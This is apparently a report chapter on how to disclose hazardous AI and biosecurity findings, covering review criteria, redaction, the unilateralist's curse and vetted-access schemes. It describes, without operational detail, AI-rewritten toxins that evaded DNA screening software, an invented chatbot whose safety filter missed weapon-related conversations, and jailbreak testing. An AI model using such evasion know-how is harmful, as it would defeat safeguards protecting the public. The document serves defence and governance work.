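| Substantial harm | If the model's help is real, how many people could one user hurt? Did the testers observe the dangerous ability itself or infer it from a harmless exercise? |
| Near-term risk | Can people use the model now, or did the developer find the problem before release? How soon will other models have the same ability? |
| Weak countermeasures | Can the developer block the behaviour? Are the weights public? Does a defence exist outside the model, such as a software patch or a vaccine? |
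| Little further information or skill | Could an untrained reader act on this passage, or would they still need a laboratory, years of practice or other missing steps? |

The question about countermeasures changes most when applied to AI, because reviewers use the answer to decide whether to withhold a detail until the problem is fixed or, if the model's weights are public, perhaps permanently.

The question about skill is harder to answer than it was in 2012. The board told reviewers to allow for the rapid spread of technology, which now includes the help a reader can get from a chatbot. A passage that once made sense only to a trained virologist may now be usable by someone who can ask a chatbot to explain it.

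Even before chatbots, published science could help start a weapons project. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra, Sperisen and colleagues, 2025) recounts that al-Qaeda's deputy leader began an anthrax programme in 2001 after studying Western biomedical publications. Working from the open literature, the group set up a crude laboratory and began growing bacteria, but it never carried out the attack it planned. A reviewer has to guess at questions such as whether better instructions would have got the group further.

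Lewis and colleagues suggest considering who is likely to misuse a detail. If the likely misusers are few and highly skilled, they probably already know any detail that is easy to discover, so publishing it mainly helps defenders. If they are many and unskilled, withholding even a detail that an expert could quickly rediscover may stop most of them. A reviewer of an AI report should usually worry about unskilled misusers, since they have the most to gain from a model's help.

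When reviewers can't tell how dangerous a detail is, Lewis and colleagues advise caution, because underestimating a hazard tends to do more harm than overestimating it. That advice alone could justify withholding nearly everything. But they also say information that clarifies a hazard is very valuable, which is a reason to show a detail of unclear danger to someone who can assess it before withholding it.

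The four attributes cover only the danger of a finding, but publishing it can sometimes warn people who might otherwise cause an accident. In 2001 Australian researchers who were trying to control mice altered the mousepox virus and found that it killed even vaccinated animals. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so critics thought the paper should never have been published. According to Lewis and colleagues, the Australian government judged publication safer largely because another laboratory might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what it was doing. Some experts later credited the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs. An AI developer could likewise accidentally create a dangerous capability that a competitor had already found but not disclosed.

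### Scores and categories

Atanda and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, turned questions like these into a scoring system. Researchers fill in a ten-question form before a project begins and a 16-question form within about eight weeks of its start. They repeat both at the end, which can catch unexpected hazards. The two forms take about an hour and a half.

Researchers rate the likelihood of misuse and its consequences from 1 to 5. The questions include whether anyone could detect misuse early or trace it to the culprit. A five-by-five grid then assigns the finding to one of four groups:

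- At low risk, no restriction applies.
- At intermediate risk, researchers publish the results without hazardous parts such as methods or sensitive data.
- At high risk, they share the results only with selected people who need them.
- At critical risk, they don't do the research.

A hypothetical study that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences falls in the intermediate group, so its authors would publish it without the methods.

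The grid works worst for rare catastrophes, as Atanda and colleagues point out. It puts a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance in the same row, so misuse that would kill a million people gets the same score whether the expected number of deaths is 100 or 10,000. The worst AI scenarios are of this kind, and a reviewer who relied on the grid alone could badly misjudge them. Atanda and colleagues recommend estimating the expected harm directly in such cases. The grid also leaves out benefits. Researchers describe those in words, and managers weigh them afterwards, with advice from an independent panel if they choose to convene one.

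Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses categories instead of scores. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 2026, separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. A security vulnerability is a reproducible weakness that nearly everyone agrees is undesirable, that could give malicious people meaningful help in the near term, and that has a feasible technical fix. The category includes universal jailbreaks and the most severe gaps in a model's safeguards against biological or cyber misuse. Transluce generally tells the developer about these before telling the public.

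Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice of behavioural flaws such as flattery, manipulation, deception and harmful responses to people in mental distress. It considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it, and whether secrecy would protect anyone. Secrecy often wouldn't, because someone who learns that a chatbot flatters its users can choose another one, and a malicious reader gains very little.

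This division is sensible, but some of the most dangerous findings don't fit it. Suppose a model with public weights gives good advice on making a weapon. No one can repair all the copies, so on a strict reading the problem isn't a security vulnerability, and it would be strange to treat it like flattery. Transluce handles such cases with an exception for information hazards, under which it may withhold details that would foreseeably do more harm than good, especially for open-weight models and other systems that nobody can feasibly patch. The hardest cases therefore still require a judgment about harm and benefit, much as they did for the NSABB.

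RAND's system mostly helps a reviewer decide how widely to share a finding, and Transluce's helps decide whether to tell the developer first. A finder could reasonably use both.

### Content, timing and distribution

The NSABB identified three things that a reviewer can change about a communication: its content, its timing and its distribution.

Changing the content usually means deleting something, and the method isn't always the best thing to delete. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggests in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* that the horsepox researchers might have reported how well their virus worked as a vaccine without mentioning where it came from. That would have avoided drawing attention to the synthesis.

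A reviewer can also replace a detail with something vaguer. Experts consulted by the Frontier Model Forum disagreed about how much to publish on the techniques testers use to strengthen a model before measuring what it can do. Many wanted full publication, because the results are hard to interpret without it. The Forum suggests that a public report might include only the general type of technique or the number of hours the testers spent. Sometimes the best change is to add context, which the NSABB listed among its options, for example by describing how the researchers managed the risks. The NSABB's decision tool also prompts reviewers to consider whether the public might misunderstand a finding or the press might sensationalise it.

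Changing the timing means agreeing on an embargo, a period when the finding stays unpublished. The board thought it might be right to wait until countermeasures were widely available. The Frontier Model Forum would allow wider sharing of a model's specific weakness after it is repaired, or after a set period such as 12 months. The advantage of a set period is that it ends even if the weakness is never repaired. But waiting can make a detail more dangerous, for example if the equipment needed to use it becomes much cheaper.

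Distribution was the weakest of the three in 2012, because nobody had built a system for sharing details selectively. The Frontier Model Forum now describes three tiers: the public, trusted networks of experts and agencies, and a private group of only those people who need the information to make a decision. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also favoured tiers. They thought an account of how an attack might unfold was often more useful to others than the exact numbers in a risk model, which are more sensitive and apply less well elsewhere.

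These choices affect one another. A report can include more detail if it goes to fewer people or comes out after the problem has been repaired. However, limits on distribution can fail. An expert who advised Atanda and colleagues warned that it is very difficult to control where information goes once a government has it, even if the government promises to share it only with those who need to know.

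### One finding written three ways

In this invented example, an independent evaluator recruits 40 people who have studied some biology at university and gives them a safe proxy, a harmless laboratory exercise that stands in for one stage of making a biological weapon. Half the volunteers use a popular chatbot and half use only a search engine. Eleven of the 20 chatbot users complete the exercise, compared with three of the 20 search engine users. The chatbot runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can change it.

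The evaluator publishes this notice:

> We tested whether a widely used chatbot helps beginners with laboratory skills relevant to biological weapons. Forty volunteers attempted a harmless exercise. Eleven of the 20 who used the chatbot completed it, compared with three of the 20 who used a search engine. We think this is a serious increase in risk. The exercise represents one stage of a long process, and completing it does not show that someone could make a weapon. The developer is working on a fix, and we are withholding the chatbot's name, the exercise and the transcripts until it is ready.

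A member of the public can see how large the effect was, what the evaluator compared it with and the limits of the result. A legislator can ask developers whether they run such tests. Neither reader can check the result. A malicious reader learns that some chatbot helps at some stage, but not which chatbot or which stage.

Security teams at other AI companies and officials at two health agencies receive a restricted summary. Letters stand in here for the real names:

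> Model M gave the help at stage S, where beginners usually fail. Filter F should have stopped the conversations but flagged none of them. The help made a large difference to volunteers with no laboratory experience and very little difference to the rest. We ask other developers to run the attached harmless exercise on their own models. We ask health agencies to review the controls on supplies for stage S. Model M's developer expects to replace filter F within a month.

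Another developer can use the summary to check whether its own model has the same problem, and a health agency can start work on a defence that doesn't depend on any developer. Neither can reproduce the conversations or judge whether the chatbot's answers were correct. If the summary leaks, a malicious reader will know which model to try and what to ask about, which is serious but less harmful than a leak of the transcripts.

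The sealed annex goes only to the developer's repair team and to one outside expert. Its first page reads:

> This annex contains the complete transcripts, the questions that filter F missed, an expert's notes on which answers were correct, and instructions for repeating the test. Readers may use it only to repair filter F or to check our finding.

These readers can reproduce the problem, fix it and say whether the evaluator was right. They could also misuse anything in the annex, so the evaluator has to trust each of them.

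Even the repair team may not need the whole record. Transluce sometimes withholds some of the inputs that defeated a model's safeguards, so it can later check whether the developer has fixed the general weakness or only the examples it was given. The evaluator could likewise leave a third of the questions out of the annex and test the repaired model on them.

The public notice doesn't name the chatbot, so users don't know which product to avoid. The evaluator should therefore name it once the new filter works.

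### What redaction cannot hide

Readers can often work out what a report leaves out. In the late 1970s, staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works, which had been a closely guarded secret, and published it. The Geneva group worried that readers could likewise fill in what was left out of the bird flu papers.

Readers can sometimes use other documents to work out what a report has redacted. In the invented example, suppose the developer of Model M announces an improved biology filter two weeks after the evaluator's notice. The announcement is harmless by itself, but a reader who sees both can guess which chatbot the notice was about. The evaluator and the developer would need to review each other's public statements and perhaps delay one of them. A reviewer can also give the redacted text to a specialist who has permission to see the annex but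 hasn't opened it, and ask what is missing. If the specialist guesses correctly, the redaction is too weak for expert readers, though it may still stop amateurs.

Leaving details out of a report can reveal a hazard too. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check the claim. When a model has crossed a danger threshold, the developer may publish little more than the overall level of risk. Each practice is reasonable, but together they let readers infer danger from a short report. If a developer usually publishes 20 pages on biology and then publishes one paragraph, attentive readers who want to misuse a model will suspect that the new one is worth trying. A developer could avoid this by choosing the format of its public reports before it runs the tests.

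The claim also remains an attention hazard even if nobody guesses the details, as the horsepox paper shows. Esvelt notes that anyone familiar with synthetic biology already knew that scientists could assemble large viruses, but most people would not have made the connection to dangerous ones without the news articles about the paper. Lewis and colleagues add that when experts argue publicly over whether a finding should have been published, malicious readers learn which approaches the experts fear most. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the public needs the claim now, or whether the people who can act on it could receive it first. The case for publishing is stronger when the public can act on the warning, or when officials have ignored a private one.

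A short report can also fail because nobody believes it, as happened when AI companies dismissed the chatbot transcripts that scientists had shown to the *New York Times*. Reviewers can reduce this problem by keeping facts that add credibility without adding danger. The Frontier Model Forum recommends publishing the volunteers' level of expertise, the results of a comparison group and the study's limitations. In the invented notice, an attacker learns nothing from the fact that three people succeeded with a search engine, but readers need it to interpret the figure of 11.

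Redaction therefore works best against unskilled readers and for a limited time. Skilled readers may well work out what was removed, and redaction also withholds the details from defenders. Even an imperfect redaction is probably worthwhile for a finding that would help thousands of amateurs, but it may do more harm than good if only a well-equipped state could misuse the finding.

### The danger of deciding alone

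Several people often know the same hazardous detail. They may belong to one test team, or work for rival companies that found the same weakness independently. Any of them can publish the detail, and the others can't make it secret again. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that harmful details will come out too often in this situation, even if everyone involved wants only the common good. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

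Suppose ten people know a detail that would do more harm than good if made public, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe and publishing it. If their judgments are independent, the chance that all ten withhold it is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes it is about 65%. In general, if *N* people each have a probability *p* of making this mistake, the chance of publication is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

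If one randomly chosen member decided for everyone, the risk would be only 10%. It rises to 65%, even though nobody in this example is careless, because the outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic about publishing. To bring the group's risk back to 10%, each member would have to cut their own chance of a mistake to about 1%.

Real judgments are not fully independent. Ten colleagues who have read the same memo may all make the same mistake, and then the risk is closer to 10% than to 65%. Judgments by people in different organisations, with different information, are closer to independent.

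A person deciding whether to publish should set a higher bar when others could also publish. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much higher in a simple model where each person estimates the net benefit of acting, with some random error. They measure the bar in units of the error's typical size (its standard deviation). The estimate should exceed 0 if only one person could act, 0.54 if two could, and 1 if four could. No one can measure the value of publishing a transcript this precisely, but the model shows that caution should increase quickly with the number of people, even in a small group.

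Scientific publishing has a similar problem. At a National Academies workshop, Michael Imperiale, the virologist who had served on the NSABB, said that researchers might respond to a restrictive journal by trying others until one accepts the paper. Whether the paper is published then depends on the most permissive journal. Imperiale thought it would help to train researchers to recognise security concerns before they begin their work, because the publication stage is far too late.

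The obvious remedy is to decide together. If the ten people in the example agreed to follow a majority vote, the detail would come out only if at least six of them made the same mistake. If they judged independently, the chance of that would be about one in 7,000. Shared mistakes would make it more likely, but the improvement would still be large.

Consulting others is awkward when the information is hazardous because, as Bostrom and colleagues note, sharing it may be the act in dispute. A finder can start with people who already know the detail, or describe the type of finding without revealing its content. A finder who can't safely ask anyone can imagine how the others would vote and act on the result, a rule that Bostrom and colleagues also propose. This is a weaker safeguard than consultation because people tend to imagine others agreeing with them.

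Bostrom and colleagues show that the same mathematics applies in the opposite case, when any one person can block something good. If ten reviewers must all approve a warning that is in fact safe and useful, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, there is also about a 65% chance that somebody blocks it. So a company that gives its lawyers, security staff and managers a veto each should expect to suppress many true warnings, even if they all act in good faith. A majority vote, or a decision by one accountable person who has heard everyone's advice, avoids both problems better than requiring unanimity.

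A broader objection to deferring to a group is that lone dissenters have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most officials with access to the papers presumably opposed a leak, so a vote would have kept the papers secret. The forum essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, among others. It argues that loyalty, punishment and the habit of conforming already discourage people from acting alone, so another rule in favour of deference would mostly hold back progress.

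Bostrom and colleagues accept part of this. They say that acting alone may have done more good than harm over history, though people may remember the successes better than the failures. They suggest that a vote could include outsiders as well as those able to act, which might have changed the result in Ellsberg's case. This matters for AI companies, where the people who know about a dangerous result often own shares whose value depends on the product, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent and may lean towards silence.

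The essay is less convincing about weapons. It says that people widely understand the dangers of sharing weapons technology, and that well-meaning individuals who act alone are at most a minor factor there. But the staff of *The Progressive* published how the hydrogen bomb works because they believed nuclear secrecy was harming the public. As far as anyone knew, only four governments had this information, and all four had chosen to keep it secret.

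Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the curse matters most where society lacks its usual checks on individual mistakes. A chemist can safely be too optimistic about a new drug, because years of trials will expose its side effects. Armstrong names rare catastrophes, poorly regulated fields and new technologies as areas without such checks, and he thought future AI would belong to all three. Publishing a weapon detail is an especially clear case of a mistake that can't be corrected later, because no further review can withdraw it.

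Much of the conflict between caution and dissent disappears if the finder decides separately whether to report a danger and whether to disclose its hazardous details. Publishing those details is irreversible, so the unilateralist's curse applies fully, and nobody should do it on their own judgment. Telling a regulator or another responsible body that the danger exists, without the details, is far less risky, and it is what a company with something to hide would most like to prevent. A finder whose colleagues want to suppress a warning therefore has good reason to report the danger without their agreement, and to leave the decision about the details to people with no stake in the product.

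## Giving the details to vetted readers only

Restricted access means giving hazardous details only to people who have proved their identity, explained why they need the details and accepted conditions on their use. Nobody managed to set this up for the bird flu papers in 2012. In October 2025 *Science* published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) with such a system already in place. Anyone can read the paper, but a non-profit organisation holds the most sensitive data and code and decides who may have them. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, writes in the company's *When AI Meets Biology* that, as far as his team knows, no leading journal had formally endorsed this approach before.

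### The Paraphrase Project

A scientist who wants a particular protein usually orders the DNA that encodes it from a specialist company. These companies use software to screen each order against known toxins and viruses. In the autumn of 2023, while preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity, Horvitz asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether freely available AI tools could rewrite a toxin so that the software no longer recognised it. Wittmann produced thousands of versions of one well-known toxin. He changed the sequence but aimed to keep the original's shape, so some versions might still be poisonous.

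Two DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, ran the versions through their screening software, which missed them. Jacob Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes one of the screening programs, tested 10,000 versions on it and it caught almost none, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon*. A White House biosecurity official read the first write-up and advised Horvitz not to distribute it.

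The team handled the finding as security researchers handle a software flaw that has no fix yet, telling only the people who could repair the software. Wittmann said in a Microsoft Research podcast that the major screening programs had a first repair within a week or two. The team then rewrote 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and 10 from viruses, to test whether the repair worked beyond the original example. This private work took ten months, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*. In about July 2024, the team revealed the flaw and the fix together to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group of more than 40 companies and organisations.

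Before the update, detection varied a lot between programs. Wittmann recalled that some flagged barely any of the rewritten proteins that seemed most likely to work. In a December 2024 preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report that the updated programs caught an average of 97% of them. A computer predicted which proteins were most likely to work, but the team never made them, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. In a harder test, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues found the updated software effective against today's widely used design tools (*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, July 2026). They expect it to fail if those tools become able to design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones.

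Deciding what to publish took far longer than the repair, a year and a half to nearly two years by Wittmann's estimate. Some of the experts the team consulted wanted full openness so that others could build defences, and some wanted nothing released. *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. Horvitz told The Tech that he wasn't surprised, because the team wanted to keep malicious readers from reproducing it.

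A journal and a group of authors had reached the same impasse in 2012. This time, Horvitz's team proposed a permanent gatekeeper and took the idea to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme indefinitely, and *Science* accepted the arrangement.

The authors sorted the withheld material into three tiers. The first holds the rewritten protein sequences. The second adds a record of which sequences the screening software flagged, which is more dangerous because it also shows which ones got through. The third holds the code that produced the sequences. Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS and one of the paper's authors, said that for each item the team asked whether making it public would change the risk at all. As a result, the *Science* paper contains a good deal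 that the preprint left out.

A skilled person could probably rebuild the first tier with the same free tools. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, most users of biological AI models encounter nothing resembling a guardrail. The restriction therefore mainly hinders people who would struggle to do the work themselves. This benefit is modest, but withholding the details takes little away from the public paper.

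### From request to appeal

The IBBIS scheme was built for one study. Two proposals from early 2026 would cover much more.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels to reduce the risk that AI models trained on such data learn to design dangerous viruses. Level 0, which contains the vast majority of biological data, carries no restrictions. Level 4 contains data on changes that make a potential pandemic virus spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity. Early evidence suggests that withholding data limits what a model can do. Two biological AI models did worse on virus-related tasks after their developers left certain virus data out of training, and one of them improved when researchers later trained it on some such data. A version of the proposal, *Biological data governance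 in an age of AI*, appeared in *Science* in February.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) deals with the tools themselves. Carter and Butchello wrote it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, after interviewing people who run or have considered running restricted systems. It sorts tools into four risk levels and distinguishes giving users a full copy of a tool from letting them use it on the host's computers.

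| | IBBIS scheme | Biosecurity Data Levels | NTI framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Data and code behind a published study | New pathogen data | Biological AI tools |
| Tiers | Three, all restricted | Five, the lowest open to all | Four, the lowest open to all |
| Who applies the rules | IBBIS and an expert committee | Oversight committees, under an independent board | The tool's developer or host |
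| Status | Open to requests since October 2025 | Proposal | Proposal |

An applicant to IBBIS gives a name, an affiliation and an intended use. Alexanian said the team based the rules on reasons to exclude people, because most people with a recognisable institution and a reason to ask should get in. Applicants without an affiliation can explain why they have none.

Carter and Butchello describe how identity checks could become stricter as the risk rises. At level 2 the host confirms an email address and some link to a relevant institution or group. At level 3 it calls the applicant or inspects a government identity document, and looks for publications or other signs of scientific work. At level 4 it also examines the project's paperwork, such as a grant, and may speak to a colleague who knows the plans. An impostor can use a university email address by stealing a password, but would find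 it much harder to produce a grant and a colleague who can describe the experiment.

Asking applicants for their purpose is useful even though they can lie about it. It gives the host something to check, and it can show that an applicant needs less than they requested. For example, a researcher who only wants to test new screening software on the rewritten sequences doesn't need the code that made them.

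At IBBIS, an expert committee then reviews the request, which takes time. Biohub, a research organisation that offers biological AI tools, warns on its *Request for Research Access* form that approval to work with restricted keywords or sequences may take up to 30 days. That delay is tolerable for a follow-up study but could be disastrous for a warning about a weakness that attackers can already use. During the emergency, the Paraphrase team chose the people who could repair the software and contacted them directly, and it opened the request system only after the repair. A disclosure channel for AI needs both direct contact and a request system, since the company best able to fix a problem may not know there is anything to ask for.

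Approved readers sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose the material. IBBIS adapts the terms to what each reader receives. For tools at their two highest risk levels, Carter and Butchello recommend forbidding readers to share the tool at all, and suggest asking for a signature instead of a click to accept. A reader who leaks a detail after signing can't claim not to have known the rules, though the leak can't be undone.

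The host must also choose how to deliver the material. The simplest way is to send a copy, which the host then no longer controls. Bloomfield and colleagues would keep the most sensitive data in a trusted research environment, a locked-down computer system where approved researchers run their own analyses and staff check the results before anything leaves. OpenSAFELY, which lets researchers study English patients' health records, works this way. A US national laboratory described by Carter and Butchello restricts access further for a model that predicts how epidemics would spread through the American population. Federal agencies send questions, the laboratory's staff run the model, and the agencies get a briefing.

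These methods protect large datasets and complicated tools much better than they protect a short fact. Nobody can memorise 70,000 protein sequences, but an expert could easily remember the missing step in a chatbot's weapon plan after reading it once, so the only real protection for that kind of detail is to limit who sees it.

Once readers have access, the host can log what each of them opens and watch for odd behaviour, such as a burst of downloads in the week before someone leaves a job. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest hidden marks that would identify the source of a leaked copy, and decoy records that no honest project would need to open. They concede that some of this technology is immature. The marks, for instance, must survive editing, and they must be hard to forge so that a thief can't frame an innocent reader. The log is itself sensitive because a spy could use it to work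 out whose computer to break into.

Restrictions should end once the danger has passed. The IBBIS scheme includes a procedure for declassifying material when the risk subsides, and Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the controls on data about a virus that is causing a serious outbreak. A host can also end an individual reader's access when a project finishes, which leaves fewer copies to steal.

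An applicant whom IBBIS turns down receives a list of reasons and can reply to them. Bloomfield and colleagues want stronger rights, including a guaranteed deadline for every decision and an appeal to an independent body. They point to the NIH's committees for human genetic data, which can take months to answer. Scientists have complained that some of the committees' decisions seem arbitrary, and appealing is difficult or impossible.

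The team's July 2026 paper also refers readers to IBBIS for its data. Neither that paper nor the October 2025 announcements give the number of people who have applied, been accepted or been refused. The scheme shows that a leading journal will accept restricted access. It is unknown how well the scheme selects readers or whether any of them has leaked the data.

### What these schemes would have supplied in 2012

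The most obvious gap in 2012 was that no organisation would hold the bird flu details and vet the people who asked for them. IBBIS, a private organisation in Geneva, has now agreed to do this for a study. Indonesia might also have accepted such an organisation more readily than an American agency. Freedom-of-information laws probably would not have covered its files, although they might still have covered a copy in a state laboratory.

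Export controls would have remained a problem. An unnamed organisation in one of Carter and Butchello's case studies, whose plans closely resemble the IBBIS scheme, expected to pay lawyers to deal with export rules. Time would also have been short, since US officials had four months between the first recommendation and the reversal, and the Paraphrase team needed more than a year to settle its arrangements with a small circle of cooperative partners. Wittmann hopes that the next team will be quicker because it can copy those arrangements.

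Biosecurity Data Levels would have helped most by prompting an earlier review of the bird flu research. Researchers would classify their data before collecting any, and an experiment to test whether a deadly flu virus could become contagious would have pointed to Level 4 from the start. The proposal also calls for an arbiter that doesn't fund the research, which would have answered the complaint that the NIH was judging its own project. But it describes an American board created by Congress, so health officials in Jakarta would have gained little unless Indonesia had joined a similar system. The proposal acknowledges that it can work in the long run only if all the major research nations adopt similar rules.

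The exception for outbreaks would have caused an argument as well. Bird flu was killing people in several countries in 2012, but slowly, and somebody would have had to decide whether the exception applied. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), an essay by an academic at the University of Virginia, suggests that the levels might have restricted much of the early research on how mutations changed the coronavirus. The exception would have covered that research eventually, but the first weeks of an outbreak, when sharing matters most, may pass before anyone declares it serious enough.

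A checking service, an idea from NTI's framework, might have suited the bird flu case particularly well, although Carter and Butchello don't apply it there. Surveillance laboratories needed to know whether a virus from a sick chicken carried worrying changes. They could have submitted the virus's sequence to the service and received an answer without seeing the list of changes. A patient user could try to reconstruct the list by submitting many invented sequences, so the host would have to limit queries and watch for suspicious patterns, as Carter and Butchello recommend for AI tools. They also warn that foreign scientists might avoid a platform run by the US government, so the choice of host would have mattered too.

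The same approach could work for some AI findings. A company that discovers a set of jailbreaks could let competitors submit their safety filters, test the filters against the jailbreaks, and report how many each one stopped. The competitors would learn whether they had a problem without receiving the jailbreaks, though they would probably need some of the jailbreaks to fix it.

### How many readers are too many

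Every additional reader is another person who might leak. The formula for the unilateralist's curse applies again, with carelessness, theft and malice added to honest misjudgment. If each of *n* readers independently has a probability *p* of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Nobody has measured *p* for people like these. If it were 0.5%, for illustration, the chance of a leak would be about 10% with 20 readers and 63% with 200, passing 50% at the 139th reader. To keep the risk at 10% with 200 readers, the host would need *p* to be no more than about 1 in 1,900.

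The risk of a leak also grows the longer readers keep their copies. If each reader has a 0.5% chance of leaking the details in a single year, 20 readers who keep their copies for ten years have a 63% chance of at least one leak. Ending access after one year lowers that to about 10%, as long as readers delete their copies and can't remember the details.

The formula also leads to a rule for deciding whether to add somebody. Let *H* be the harm that a leak would do. With *n* readers, the expected harm is *H* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*]. Adding one more reader raises the chance of a leak by

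[1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n*+1)] − [1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*] = *p*(1 − *p*)^*n*,

which is the chance that the new reader leaks and nobody else does. If *B* is the help that the host expects from the new reader, beyond what the existing readers already provide, then the reader is worth adding only if

*B* > *p*(1 − *p*)^*n* × *H*.

Suppose a leak would do 1,000 units of harm and *p* is 0.5%. Admitting the first reader then adds 5 units of expected harm. A company whose repair would prevent 50 units of harm should clearly get the details, but an academic whose study might prevent 2 should not. If a leak from a less sensitive tier would do only 100 units of harm, giving the academic access to that tier adds 0.5 units of expected harm, which is worthwhile provided that tier has enough detail for the study. Tiers therefore let a host admit people it would otherwise have to refuse.

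Each new reader adds less expected harm as the group grows, because somebody else is increasingly likely to have leaked already. The 201st reader in this example adds less than 2 units. A host that applies the rule to applicants one at a time could keep finding that each new one adds little harm, and end up with a list that does more harm than good. It is safer to count the full *p* × *H*, or 5 units here, against every reader, and to check now and then whether the list as a whole is worth its total risk.

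The Paraphrase team reasoned similarly, without a formula. Beal asked his colleagues, "Who can we safely tell?" They decided that anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours was close enough to the problem to include, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. Telling such a person adds little risk, because the details give them almost nothing they couldn't produce themselves. In the formula, *H* is small for that reader, so even slight help justifies telling them. This reasoning is weaker when the expert has never thought of the idea, since the news that it works may be the most valuable part.

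Readers also differ in how likely they are to leak, and one risky reader can account for most of the total risk. If nineteen readers each have a 0.1% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one of them leaks is about 2%. Adding one reader with a 10% chance raises that to almost 12%. Vetting therefore helps most by keeping out the occasional very risky applicant, which reduces risk much more than making twenty reliable people slightly more reliable.

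The formula assumes that readers leak independently, but often they don't. Twenty people who work in one building may share a network, and a single break-in would expose all their copies. The true chance of a leak can then be lower than the formula gives, because the twenty risks are largely the same risk. The host could also be hacked, however few readers it admits. A 2% chance of that would raise the total for 20 readers from about 10% to about 11%.

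Other connections make the formula too optimistic. People may guard a secret less carefully once they know that 200 others have it. A leak from a large group is also harder to trace, so a reader tempted to leak has less to fear. An intelligence service would look for the reader with the worst security rather than pick one at random. In all these cases *p* rises as the list grows, so the 63% for 200 readers could be an underestimate.

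### Who is left out, and who pays

Many researchers object that vetting favours rich institutions. A host in Europe or America will recognise a famous university but may know nothing about a provincial laboratory in Indonesia or Nigeria. Carter and Butchello's interviewees raised this repeatedly. They recommended flexible criteria and a human reviewer, because an automatic check would reject people with unfamiliar credentials. Carter and Butchello add that hosted access can widen participation, since many scientists lack the computers or expertise to run a tool that is free to download.

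The marginal-reader rule strengthens this objection. A laboratory in a country with an outbreak could do more good with the details than a famous university far away, which would make its *B* high. A host that treats prestige as a sign of reliability may also be estimating *p* badly. Excluding such a laboratory could make everyone less safe, besides being unfair.

A reviewer with the flexibility to make an exception for an unknown scientist can also make one for a friend, or refuse a critic. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want clear technical rules that leave little room for local judgment. Both positions are reasonable, but a host can't fully satisfy both. One workable compromise is to admit people by fixed rules and require a human to review every refusal, so that discretion can only widen access. This would let in some applicants a suspicious reviewer would have stopped, which is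 a reason to use it only for the less dangerous tiers.

Favouritism is a concern at IBBIS because Alexanian helped to write the study whose data her organisation controls. A scientist who suspects that the paper is wrong has to ask Alexanian's employer for the evidence. The expert committee and the written reasons for refusal offer some protection, but applicants who are refused send their reply to IBBIS itself, and the launch accounts mention no outside body that could overrule it. The independent appeal that Bloomfield and colleagues propose would be an improvement. Such an appeal would be even more necessary if an AI company held the only transcripts of its own model's failures.

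Vetting can also deter honest applicants. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said that some scientists may not want to identify themselves because they fear their research interests will make them targets of funding cuts or intimidation. A host can collect less personal information and keep it for a shorter time, but it can't offer anonymity because it needs to know who its readers are.

Restricted access costs money for as long as it lasts, because somebody has to check applicants, draft agreements and keep the computers secure. The national laboratories in Carter and Butchello's study already had the staff and equipment, while smaller organisations struggled with legal fees and hosting costs. Trusted research environments cost the most, especially if researchers want to train AI models inside them. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that Congress pay to build a shared one, with user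 fees helping to cover its running costs. Microsoft's endowment covered these costs for its own study, but few university laboratories have a sponsor of that size.

Restricting a release can also hurt an academic's career, though this harm is less visible. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), which shares an author with the COVID-19 essay, describes the problem from that author's experience on promotion committees. These committees took years to start rewarding scientists for releasing software openly, and most still wouldn't count a restricted release as a comparable achievement. A young researcher who responsibly restricts a release may therefore get less credit for the work. Journals could help by treating restricted data as a proper part of a publication, as *Science* did. The incentive to release openly is weaker in AI companies, where employees don't usually need public releases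 to advance.

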